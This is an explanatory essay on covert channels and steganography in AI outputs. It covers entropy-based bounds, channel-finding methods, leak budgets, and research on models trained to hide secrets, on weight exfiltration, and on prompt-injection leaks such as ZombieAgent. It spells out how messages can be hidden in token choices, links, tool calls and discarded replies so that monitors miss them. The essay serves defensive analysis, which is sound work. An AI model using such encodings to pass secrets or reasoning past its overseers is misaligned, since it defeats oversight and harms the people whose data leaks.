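# Measuring and Limiting the Hidden Information in AI Outputs

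## Covert channels and how a language model chooses its words

A covert channel carries information along a path that a system's designers never intended. Computer scientists have studied them since the early 1970s, at first in large shared computers. AI systems also have covert channels, because their text, numbers, code and timing can all carry a message to someone who knows how to read it. Anyone who gives an AI system a secret therefore has reason to ask how many bits of it could get out, and which output restrictions would lower that number.

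### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, the service, on his own confidential data. The service has to read the data to do its job, but its owner should never learn them. If the service does its job badly, the customer can point to the wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson asked how to confine such a program so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller.

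A service can leak data through its bill even when the obvious routes, such as files that the owner can open later, are blocked. The owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service can choose the amount so that it encodes something about the data. If any charge from $10.00 to $10.99 looks plausible, the service has a hundred amounts to choose from, and its choice can convey a little over six and a half bits. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that reaching zero would take "more far-reaching measures".

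Lampson proposed letting the customer determine the bill, as with a purchase order. The service publishes its prices, the customer computes the charge, and the service can refuse the job but cannot change the charge. If the service refuses only after seeing the data, the refusal can still leak one bit. The program can also leak information through its effect on the machine's speed. To prevent this, the operating system would have to make that effect follow a set pattern, perhaps by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Lampson thought this might be very inefficient. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the more efficient alternative of bounding the channel's capacity instead of closing it.

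An AI assistant can take the place of the service, with its replies in place of the bill. For example, an assistant might hold a 256-bit encryption key and one yes-or-no medical fact about a client. It needs both secrets for its work but should reveal neither. It answers customers in replies of 500 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word.

### Storage channels, timing channels and steganography

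A storage channel carries information in what a program writes or sends, while a timing channel carries it in the timing of events. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives examples of both. In the storage channel example, a program with access to secrets signals one bit by leaving a file in a directory or removing it. Unix refuses to delete a directory that still has files in it, so a program without access can read the bit by trying to delete the directory and seeing whether the command fails. In the timing channel example, the sending program varies how much of its share of processor time it uses, and the receiving program measures how long it waits for its own turn.

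Gligor concedes that storage and timing channels are not fundamentally different in theory, and a designer can turn a timing channel into a storage channel by replacing the clock with a stored variable. In practice, they need different remedies. Fixing the wording of the assistant's replies doesn't control the pauses between tokens. Sending the replies on a fixed schedule can control those pauses, but it leaves the wording unchanged.

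Steganography is the hiding of a message inside ordinary-looking content so that nobody notices it. Because the term refers to concealment, it can overlap with either of the other two terms. A reply whose word choices spell out the key is a storage channel, and it is also steganography if it reads like any other reply. Putting the message in a line of gibberish at the end of a reply also creates a storage channel, but does little to hide that a message is there.

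The meaning of "covert channel" has changed over time. Lampson used "covert" only for channels not intended to transfer information, such as the load on the machine, and he classed the bill as a legitimate channel that the service misuses. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, found that people had come to call storage and timing channels covert, and classed cases like the bill as "information hiding", where two parties may talk but a censor restricts the subject. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, treats the bill as a covert channel. This broader sense suits language models because their permitted replies are the most obvious place to hide information.

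### The prisoners' problem

The censor is a prison warden in the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) gives a version in which Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. The warden reads everything they write to each other and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Alice succeeds if she gets information to Bob without making the warden suspicious.

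Alice is the sender, Bob the receiver and the warden the observer. In the assistant example, the sender is the assistant, the receiver is any customer who knows the code, and the observer is the operator who logs the replies. A passive observer only reads messages, while an active one may also change them or hold them back. Cachin assumes that the observer knows the whole method except for a secret key that the sender and receiver share. A defender should be equally cautious about the sender, so a bound on leakage should hold even if the sender uses a code the operator has not thought of.

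Cachin treats the warden's job as a statistical test. Innocent letters follow one probability distribution and letters with hidden content follow another, and the warden has to decide which distribution produced a given letter. If the two are identical, he can do no better than guess. Cachin gives the example of a digital picture that Alice is allowed to send. Many slightly different versions of the picture look the same to the eye, and Alice sends a random one whether or not she has anything to hide. When she is hiding a message, the message determines which version she sends.

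This only works if random choice is already normal. A string of random bits can hide an encrypted message perfectly, but Cachin points out that no warden would let the prisoners exchange random bits.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The information such a choice can carry is measured in bits. A fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so learning the result answers one yes-or-no question, which is one bit. Two coins have four equally likely outcomes, so learning both results gives two bits. In general, a choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits.

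Most choices are uneven, and Claude Shannon dealt with those in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. An outcome with probability $p$ is worth $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare outcomes count for more, and the entropy $H$ is the average over all outcomes:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has none. One of Shannon's own examples is a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

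$$H = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac18 \times 3 + \tfrac18 \times 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

Four equally likely letters would give 2 bits. The figure of 1.75 is the lowest average number of binary digits per letter that any code can achieve over a long run of letters. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 achieves this average.

Entropy measures uncertainty, and a leak is a reduction in somebody's uncertainty. Let $X$ be the secret and $Y$ the output that the receiver sees. Write $H(X|Y)$ for the uncertainty about the secret that remains, on average, once the receiver has seen the output. The mutual information is the difference:

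$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

If the medical fact is equally likely to be yes or no, the receiver starts with one bit of uncertainty. A reply that opens with "Certainly" for yes and "Of course" for no removes all of it, so the mutual information between the opening and the fact is one bit. If the opening is independent of the fact, the mutual information is zero.

Shannon considers a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line delivers 919 bits of information a second, not 990, because nothing shows the receiver which digits are wrong. With enough noise, half of the digits are still correct by luck, but no information arrives because flipping a coin would work as well.

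The capacity of a channel is the most mutual information that any use of it can achieve per token, per reply or per second. Shannon proved that a suitable code can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below capacity, and that above capacity the excess information is lost. Capacity is therefore the right quantity for a defender to bound, because the limit holds for every code, including codes nobody has invented yet. Noise lowers the capacity, but a patient sender can still get a message through whatever capacity remains. Lampson had seen this for machine load, where coding works however small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

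The definitions imply two upper limits on how much the receiver can learn about the secret from an output. The first is the information in the secret itself, which is 256 bits for a randomly chosen key and at most one bit for the medical fact. The second is the entropy of the output.

### How a language model produces text

For a language model, that entropy comes from the way it generates text, one token at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

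$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_w e^{z_w/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probabilities spread. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Putting these into the two formulas gives:

| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
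| 0.5 | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.69 bits |
| 1 | 64% | 20% | 14% | 2% | 1.39 bits |
| 2 | 45% | 25% | 21% | 8% | 1.78 bits |

The scores are the same in every row, but the entropy at temperature 2 is more than two and a half times the entropy at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1 and the entropy approaches zero. Many systems also narrow the list of candidates before choosing a token. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes the two usual methods. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus or top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds $p$.

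*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two equivalent ways to draw a token from these probabilities. In inverse transform sampling, the computer lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, picks a random point and outputs the token whose stretch contains it. With Shannon's four letters, A covers 0 to 0.5 and B covers 0.5 to 0.75, so a draw of 0.6 gives B. The Gumbel-max trick divides each token's score by the temperature, adds separate random noise to each result and outputs the token with the largest total. The noise is distributed so that each token wins with exactly its own probability. The trick runs faster on graphics processors, and according to *DiFR* (2025) most modern inference engines use it.

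Both methods get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a program that computes a random-looking sequence from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that the sampler therefore picks the same token every time if the probabilities and the seed are both fixed. This is not quite true on real hardware. *DiFR* points out that numerical noise in computing the scores can change a token even when the seed is identical, and *Stochastic CHAOS* adds that such variation persists at temperature zero.

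### Where a hidden message fits

Someone who reads a reply sees the tokens but not the random numbers used to choose them. A sender can therefore replace those numbers with the bits of a well-encrypted message, which also look random. Running Shannon's code backwards gives a small example. The sender reads a stream of encrypted bits and writes A for 0, B for 10, C for 110 and D for 111. Since 0 and 1 are equally likely at each step, A comes up half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each, which are exactly the frequencies of the innocent source. The receiver turns the letters back into bits. The channel carries its full 1.75 bits per letter, and a warden who counts letters finds nothing wrong.

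If every token of a 500-token reply offered a choice like that, the reply could carry 875 bits, more than three times the length of the key. Real text is less even, with some tokens almost forced and others open to many alternatives. Shannon estimated that the structure of ordinary English determines about half of what people write and that they choose the other half freely.

Entropy at the model's usual settings limits the hidden information only if the sender keeps to the model's usual probabilities. A sender that does not need to avoid suspicion could pick any token, and a free choice among 100,000 tokens carries 16.6 bits. Setting the temperature to zero takes the choice away from an honest sampler, but a dishonest sender can still put a different token in the reply unless somebody checks. Any bound on hidden bits therefore depends on an assumption about which outputs the observer will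 let through.

### Why a useful channel narrows but does not close

A channel has zero capacity when its output cannot depend on the secret. One way to ensure this is to make the output completely predictable. Shannon's example is a machine that computes the digits of π. Its output has no entropy, and nobody needs a channel to send it because a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits. The purchase order works on the same principle. But an operator who could predict every reply without knowing the secrets would not need the assistant. People consult it because they do not know what it will answer, and a reply can carry a hidden message only when there is such uncertainty.

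Schroeder de Witt restates Lampson's problem for AI agents along these lines. In his version, the customer cannot compute the bill and can only judge whether it looks roughly plausible. An operator reading an assistant's replies is in the same position. The remaining guarantee is a limit on the total hidden information, equal to the capacity per message times the number of messages. He argues that reduction can lower this limit but "cannot set it to zero at positive utility".

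This claim holds for an assistant that must hold the secrets and write replies nobody else could have written, but not for every system. If the operator can keep the key and the medical fact out of the assistant's reach, the assistant has no secret to leak. A trusted party can also compute some useful outputs for itself, such as Lampson's bill. Rerunning the same model with a seed that the sender did not choose removes much of the freedom in the draw, but it does not help if the model's probabilities shift with the secret. Finding the channels is also a practical obstacle, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

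How much a narrow channel matters depends on the secret. Millen asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret if it leaked at even one bit per second. It would last under nine minutes, and the assistant's 256-bit key about half as long. At one bit per reply, the 256-bit key takes 256 replies to leak, which gives an operator time to replace it. The medical fact takes only one bit, so it can go out in the first reply. Schroeder de Witt's main point is that a sender that can pick out the most damaging fact will use whatever capacity remains to send it, so a leak of only a few bits can still do serious harm. His note argues this without reporting an experiment, though the one-bit case follows from simple arithmetic.

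By his reasoning, capacity reduction protects such a fact only if the remaining capacity is smaller than the fact's entropy, here one bit. That limit applies to all the replies combined. A channel that carries a hundredth of a bit per reply could carry the whole answer after a hundred replies. An operator who cannot reduce the capacity to zero therefore needs a leak budget, a number of hidden bits to tolerate over a stated period, much as US evaluators of secure computers once set guideline rates in bits per second.

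## Listing the channels in an AI system's output

A leak budget covers only the channels that the operator knows about, so the operator has to search for channels before measuring them. Gligor describes a channel as a combination of something in the system that can vary, an operation that lets the sender change it, and an operation that lets the receiver notice the change. The analyst looks for every such combination. Gligor's guide compares information-flow analysis, noninterference and the shared resource matrix as ways to find them. UC Davis (2026) still teaches all three in its computer security course.

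### Information-flow analysis

Information-flow analysis goes through a program statement by statement and records what each one could reveal. A statement that copies $b$ into $a$ sends information from $b$ to $a$. Less obviously, a conditional statement can reveal information about a variable without copying it. If a program sets $w$ to $b$ when $v$ equals $k$, and to $c$ otherwise, anyone who sees $w$ may learn something about $v$. The analyst gives each variable a security level and forbids flows from a higher level to a lower one. A theorem prover then tries to show that every flow obeys this rule, and each failure marks a possible channel.

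According to Gligor, this method misses no channel in the text it covers, but most of its alarms can be false. On SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, it left 68 formulas unproved, and only 14 of them pointed to covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and 116 of them were false. Many false alarms occur because the security level of an internal variable changes with the process using it, and because a check elsewhere in the code may already block the flow.

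Some AI agents now run a version of this analysis while they work. *SPA* (2026) describes systems that label everything the model reads, combine the labels into one for the whole context, and check each tool call against that combined label. If an operator applied the same rule to an assistant's replies, every reply after the assistant read an encryption key would count as secret, even if the key had not influenced it.

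Software that looks for particular secret values has the opposite problem. The monitor in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) tags sensitive values on the way in and looks for them on the way out. It cannot catch a value that leaves the model in an unfamiliar encoding, so it also limits the total capacity of the output.

### Noninterference

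Noninterference compares what a receiver sees with what it would have seen if the sender had done nothing. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two processes on the same system, and let $w$ be a sequence of inputs that ends with one from $Y$. Write $Y(w)$ for the output that $Y$ gets in response to that last input, and $w/X$ for the same sequence without any of $X$'s inputs. Then $X$ does not interfere with $Y$ if, for every such sequence,

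$$Y(w) = Y(w/X)$$

The definition covers whole histories because $X$'s input might affect $Y$'s output only after a delay. Nobody can check every history, but the unwinding theorem shows that checking single steps is enough. Each input from $X$ must leave the system in a state that $Y$ can never distinguish from the previous one.

This method avoids the false flows of information-flow analysis, but Gligor thought it might be impractical to apply by hand to a large system, and better suited to isolated processes than to system cores with many shared variables. The outputs it covers are data values, error messages and acknowledgements, so it misses a pause unless the analyst includes timing in the model.

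An operator could run a similar test on an assistant by repeating a conversation with the same seed and changing only the medical fact. Any difference in the output would show that the fact had an effect. But matching outputs would rule out an effect only in the conversations tried, and a language model has no labelled internal variables to base a step-by-step proof on. The test would also flag legitimate behaviour, since an assistant's work will sometimes require it to answer differently because of the fact.

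### The shared resource matrix

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) presents a method that works on program code, formal specifications and plain English descriptions. The analyst draws a table with a row for each attribute that more than one process can reach and a column for each operation. An R in a cell means the operation reads the attribute, and an M means the operation modifies it. An attribute can be a storage channel only if its row contains both letters.

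The analyst then adds indirect reads. In one of Kemmerer's examples, a login operation reads the password file and updates a record of active users, which a second operation reads. The second operation never opens the password file, but information about a password might still reach it through that record, so it also gets an R in the password file's row. The analyst repeats this step until there are no more indirect reads to add.

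Each candidate then gets one of four labels: L if the two processes already have a legal way to communicate, N if the receiver learns nothing useful, S if the sender and receiver are the same process, and P if it is a potential channel. To show that a potential channel is real, the analyst must find a scenario in which the sender can force the change and the receiver can detect it. The sender and receiver also need a signal to start communicating and stay synchronized, which may travel over another, smaller channel.

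Kemmerer tried this on a toy system in which processes open, lock, read and write files. He found two potential storage channels, one of which depends on whether a file is open. A process with permission to read the file signals a 1 by opening it and a 0 by leaving it closed. Another process, with permission only to write, receives the bit by trying to lock the file, which fails if the file is open. Each file carries one bit at a time, so two processes could send many bits at once by using many files.

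A matrix built from an incomplete description of a system will be incomplete too. Gligor compared a matrix based on the manuals of Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of its source code. The manuals left out about half of the relevant operations for one of the three variables he examined, and a third for another. The operator of an AI assistant has a similar problem, because nobody can simply read from a model's weights which features of a reply depend on a secret. Tools are easier to document. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that each tool declare its inputs, outputs and side effects, which an analyst needs to fill in a column.

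### Three kinds of sender

The checks available to the observer depend on who the sender is. The sender may be a compromised server, where the model is honest but an attacker's software alters its output. In the threat model of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the attacker controls every outgoing message, and an outside partner may choose the prompts and sampling settings. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) assumes that the sender also knows how the detector works, and studies senders with and without access to the seed. The receiver knows the code and sees the reply. The observer has a clean copy of the model and can rerun the prompt to see whether the tokens match, but this check works only when the sender is a compromised server.

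The sender can also be the model itself, if it has learned to choose words that carry a message. The server is then honest, and rerunning the model produces the same message. Meier, Wahle and colleagues fine-tuned models to take secrets from their context and hide them in natural-looking text. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reprints their paper. The models sent 32-bit secrets with 87% accuracy, and with over 97% when the receiver took a majority vote across three outputs. The receiver had to know the code but did not need to control the prompt.

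An observer can examine such a model's text or its internals. Ordinary capability tests are unlikely to help. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) reports that models trained to carry 32 hidden bits scored, on average, only 0.8% to 6.4% lower on standard benchmarks. Probes of the models' activations, the numbers they compute internally, did better. For all five base models, the readings rose well above those of the unmodified version. This comparison requires a base model that the observer trusts, and it concerns models that somebody deliberately trained to send messages. *NEST* (February 2026) found that frontier models could not yet reliably hide their reasoning in innocent-looking text, though newer models may be able to.

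The third kind of sender is an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. Microsoft (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection and notes that the instructions may be hidden in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters. The outsider does not know the secret in advance and need not see the conversation, because the model finds the secret and encodes it. The outsider is often also the receiver, and may only need to watch the requests that reach a website. The operator can inspect incoming documents and restrict where the output can go. Rerunning the model does not help, since a clean copy would read the same instructions. Microsoft assumes that some injections will get past its detectors, so it also uses fixed rules to block known ways of leaking data, such as certain untrusted links.

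### A matrix for the example assistant

Suppose the assistant works for a company that books medical appointments. It uses the 256-bit key to open client records and the medical fact to decide which appointments suit the client. Clients see its 500-token replies appear token by token. The replies can include prices and links. The assistant can also call one tool to book appointments and another to query an outside supplier. The operator logs the text of the replies.

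In the matrix below, the first two columns show what the sender can do. The next two show ways to receive a message, either as a customer reading the reply or as an outside website or supplier getting a request. The last column shows what reaches the operator's log.

| What can vary | Write reply | Call tool | Read reply | Get request | Log reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | M | | R | | R |
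| Invisible characters | M | | R | | Depends on the log |
| Digits | M | | R | | R |
| Order of items | M | | R | | R |
| Length | M | | R | | R |
| Links | M | | R | R | R |
| Tool calls | | M | R (indirect) | R | |
| Refusals | M | | R | | R |
| Timing | M | M | R | R | |

Every row has both an M and an R, so every row is a candidate. All three kinds of sender can affect every row, but not equally well. A compromised server can delay a token by a chosen amount, whereas a model can affect timing only through what it writes and which tools it calls.

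Each reply has exactly 500 tokens, so its total length gives the receiver no information and gets the label N. The lengths of the sentences and paragraphs still vary, so they get the label P. If the client asks about her own medical fact and the company is allowed to tell her, that exchange gets the label L.

Invisible characters are part of Unicode, the standard set of computer characters. A customer cannot see them on the screen, but a program can find them in the copied text. The operator can find them too if the log preserves the original characters and somebody checks.

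Links can leak data whether or not the model composes the web address itself. Microsoft describes planted instructions that make a model insert an image whose address contains the secret. The user's browser sends that address to the attacker when it loads the image, without a click. The ZombieAgent attack, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, instead gives ChatGPT a ready-made address for each of the 26 letters and ten digits, and one for the space. ChatGPT then spells out the data by requesting these addresses in order. With 37 addresses, each request can carry 5.2 bits, so fifty requests are enough for the assistant's key.

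Whether the assistant makes a tool call can itself be a signal. Microsoft points out that an attacker who can observe some effect of the call learns one bit this way. Customers do not see the assistant's calls, but a booking removes an appointment from the list offered to the next customer, which is why the table has an indirect R. Whether the assistant refuses a request can likewise carry one bit.

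### How a list goes wrong

A list of channels can be incomplete because nobody thought of something as output. In the attacks that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, the receiver decodes the message using log-probabilities. Some services return these numbers with the text to show how likely the leading candidates were for each token. An operator who lists only the features of the text would miss them. Removing the log-probabilities from the output stops the decoder used in those attacks, but a sender could switch to a slower code that needs only the text.

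Discarded replies are even easier to overlook. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* warns that a server could keep restarting the model until it gets a reply that suits the message. Suppose the receiver reads an even word count as yes and an odd one as no. If the two are equally common, the server needs two attempts on average to send the medical fact, and the honest model produced every token it sends. Each extra bit doubles the number of attempts, so ten bits take about a thousand. The operator can detect this channel only by counting the retries.

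Developers of secure systems made similar omissions. On SCOMP, according to Gligor, much of the code for performance monitoring, auditing and debugging had no formal specification because people considered it irrelevant to security. That code could still contain variables that carried a message. Kemmerer added a row to his matrix when he moved from the English description of his toy system to a formal one, because only the formal version listed the result of a query as an attribute. For an AI assistant, the things to check include error messages and usage counts.

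Even a complete list can mislead an operator who examines each row separately. Suppose the assistant flips a coin to decide whether prices or opening hours come first in a reply. If the medical fact is no, the assistant begins with "Certainly" when prices come first and "Of course" when opening hours do. If the fact is yes, it swaps the two phrases. The order and the opening phrase are each random whatever the fact is, so each has zero mutual information with the fact, but together they reveal it completely.

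Agents can leak data in much the same way, through a series of permitted steps. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on a Microsoft warning about tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions. In the example, an analyst's agent follows such instructions, collects invoices and includes them in a normal-looking request to the tool, which passes them to the attacker. The company has approved the tool, the analyst has permission to read the invoices, and the request goes to an allowed server, so a check of any one step would find nothing wrong.

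Gligor suggests estimating the combined rate of parallel channels by adding their individual rates. In the coin-flip example, adding the leakage measured in each row gives zero, although one bit leaks. Adding the entropies instead gives a valid upper limit, because the entropy of a combination never exceeds the sum of the individual entropies. The order and the opening each have one bit of entropy, so the limit is two bits.

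## Deciding how many hidden bits are too many

An upper limit on what the channels can carry is useful only if the operator knows how low it has to be. The US guideline rates were an early attempt to set that level, but later writers objected that a rate is a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows what the secret is.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The Orange Book was the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for evaluating secure computers. One of its chapters, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classed any channel that could carry more than 100 bits per second as "high". Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced output. The chapter considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. Getting every channel below that rate could make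 some systems too slow, so it also recommended that systems be able, wherever possible, to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

The chapter tolerated some leakage because slowing a channel often slows legitimate users too. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a database in which every user must approve an update. One user knows a secret and signals a 1 by refusing and a 0 by approving. The receiver proposes updates and sees only whether they go through. Suppose 13 other users each refuse 10% of the time for their own reasons, which adds noise. By the paper's formulas, the channel then carries at most 0.15 bits per attempt, and an honest update takes about five attempts. If the system forces the refusal rate up to 30%, the capacity falls to 0.005 bits per attempt, but an honest update takes 211 attempts on average.

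Millen thought the 100-bit figure was out of date. It came from the ASR-33 teletype, which was already rare when he wrote, while some nearly unavoidable hardware channels ran at thousands of bits per second. He also questioned the lower threshold, using his example of the leaking encryption key. At one bit every ten seconds, the rate at which auditing was supposed to start, the assistant's 256-bit key would leak in 43 minutes and the medical fact in ten seconds.

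### Small messages

Capacity has a further weakness as a measure of risk, because it describes the average rate over an endlessly long message. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a noiseless channel that slows down as it is used. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, so the capacity is

$$C = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

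Yet four bits get through in 15 ticks without a single error. The medical fact would take one tick. The key would take $2^{256} - 1$ ticks, far longer than the age of the universe even if a tick lasts a nanosecond. A capacity of zero therefore describes the danger to the key fairly but is very misleading about the danger to the medical fact. Another of their examples, a channel that delivers 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards, also has a capacity of zero.

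Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies what the operator will tolerate in terms of the message's length in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. The operator can tighten the criterion when the secrets become more sensitive. Moskowitz and Kang did not recommend particular values, so an operator has to work them out for each secret.

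How much of a 256-bit key leaks matters because a receiver can guess the missing bits. Someone who has learned 216 bits has $2^{40}$ keys left to try, about a trillion, which a single computer can get through. With only 128 bits learned, $2^{128}$ keys remain, too many for all the world's computers together. If trying keys is the best attack available, a limit of 128 leaked bits over the life of the key is reasonable, but a limit of 255 is not.

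The period a budget must cover also depends on the secret. A key's budget only has to last until the operator replaces the key, but the budget for a client's diagnosis has to cover every reply that could ever reveal it, because the diagnosis can't be replaced. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, fall somewhere in between. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* points out that a theft lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. But 10,000 compromised servers could each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone had time to react.

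*Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* (Carrara and Adams, 2016) draws a related distinction between fixed-source and continuous-source systems. In a fixed-source system, leaking a small, fixed amount of information is enough to break security. In a continuous-source system, security fails only if information leaks at a high enough rate for as long as the channel runs. Carrara and Adams argue that Shannon capacity is a poor measure of risk, particularly for fixed-source systems. An assistant that holds a key is a fixed-source system, so its leak budget should be a total number of bits. If the worry is that someone could follow a constant stream of new customer messages, a budget in bits per day makes more sense.

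### A sender that chooses what to leak

So far the budget has depended on the size of the secret. But size can be a poor guide to harm if, as Schroeder de Witt fears, the sender picks out the most damaging fact. Leaking one arbitrary bit of a client's file would probably do little harm, but a strategic sender would use one bit to reveal whether the client has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.

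The receiver has to know which question the bit answers, and sending the question would use more of the channel. Schroeder de Witt argues that the two sides may not need to send it. If they share enough knowledge of the world, the same question may seem the obvious one to both of them. Game theorists call this a Schelling point. The channel then has to carry only the answer.

He concludes that a bound on bits is also a bound on harm only if at least one of the following is true:

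- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to settle on the same damaging question.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact they could settle on.

Ordinary capacity reduction often achieves the last of these when the harm is spread over many bits. The key is one example, since no single bit of it is worth much. Model weights are another, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole.

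The argument departs less from earlier work than it first appears to. Schroeder de Witt says that a conventional program has no reason to prefer one part of a file to another, but covert-channel analysts usually assumed that somebody malicious had written the program. Millen described a Trojan horse, a hostile program planted inside the system, that has to find the sensitive data before it can leak them. Its author could decide in advance which data to look for. Similarly, an outsider who plants instructions in a document can tell the assistant which question to answer. The outsider and the assistant then need no Schelling point, and the assistant needs no strategy of its own.

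The new case is a model that works out both the question and the code without any prior arrangement, and there is less evidence for it. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games. He describes research on whether independent agents can agree on compatible hidden codes as preliminary. That research suggests that success depends on factors such as repeated contact and shared materials.

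His capacity condition is too loose. A channel limited to half a bit in total is below the medical fact's one bit of entropy, but it could still let the receiver guess the fact correctly 89% of the time. A limit of a tenth of a bit allows up to 68%, and a hundredth allows up to 56%, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The stricter condition he gives elsewhere in the note, that the channel must carry "almost no information" about the fact, is the one to use.

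Rare facts need an even smaller budget. If one client in a hundred has the diagnosis, the entropy of the fact is only 0.08 bits. A budget of 0.1 bits of mutual information per client would therefore allow the assistant to reveal every client's status completely.

Schroeder de Witt's claim that bits need not limit harm also has a partial answer. He acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, already score leaks by what the attacker gains from them. He replies that their models fix in advance what the attacker values, whereas strategic agents can choose for themselves. But one limit holds whatever the attacker values, provided that a wrong guess does him no harm. Suppose the output can take only $M$ values. Without seeing it, the attacker could pick one of the $M$ values at random and act as if it had arrived, and he would be right one time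 in $M$. Seeing the real output can therefore multiply his expected gain by at most $M$, so a single bit can at most double it.

Doubling the chance of guessing a 256-bit key makes no practical difference, but doubling an even chance of guessing the medical fact makes the guess certain. When wrong guesses carry a penalty, the doubling limit no longer applies to the expected gain. A blackmailer who would lose as much from a false accusation as he would gain from a true one can expect to make nothing at even odds. One bit is enough to guarantee him a profit, so Schroeder de Witt's warning holds in this case.

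### Adding up the leak

To compare a channel with a budget, the operator has to add up everything that it could carry over the whole period:

$$L = r \times t \times n$$

Here $r$ is the most hidden bits a token can carry, $t$ is the number of tokens in a reply, and $n$ is the number of replies that could depend on the secret. If $r$ varies between tokens, the operator adds up the limits for each token instead. These must be upper limits, because leakages measured separately can add up to less than the true total, as in the coin flip example.

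The table applies a rate of 0.01 bits per token, or five bits per 500-token reply, to the assistant's two secrets and to a terabyte of model weights. A terabyte is a realistic size, since *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 100 bits per second | Time at 1 bit per second | Replies at 0.01 bits per token |
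|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 8 trillion | 2,500 years | 250,000 years | 1.6 trillion |
| Encryption key | 256 | 2.6 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 52 |
| Medical fact | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 1 |

A rate that is negligible for the weights is therefore still far too high to protect the medical fact. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the attacks that escaped their detector, some of which carried a few hundredths of a bit per token. Limiting leaks to such rates might slow the theft of weights enough to matter, but it does not protect small secrets.

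The count $n$ has to include replies to every user. A limit of 50 replies per customer would not protect the key, because 52 cooperating customers could collect it from one reply each. Each secret therefore needs a single budget that covers all the accounts that might pool what they receive. With a budget of 128 bits and a leak of five bits per reply, the operator would have to replace the key after 25 replies in total.

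The operator can reduce $n$ for the medical fact by limiting when the assistant has access to it. If the assistant loads a client's file only while serving that client and keeps nothing afterwards, its replies to other clients cannot depend on her diagnosis. If it keeps all the files open all day, every reply counts towards every client's budget.

### Caps on outgoing data

For very large secrets, an operator can avoid estimating $r$ by capping how much data leaves the data centre over its network. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes through its network, however the thief encoded them. The cap does not cover data carried out on a disk, and the operator has to count towards it any information that message timing could carry.

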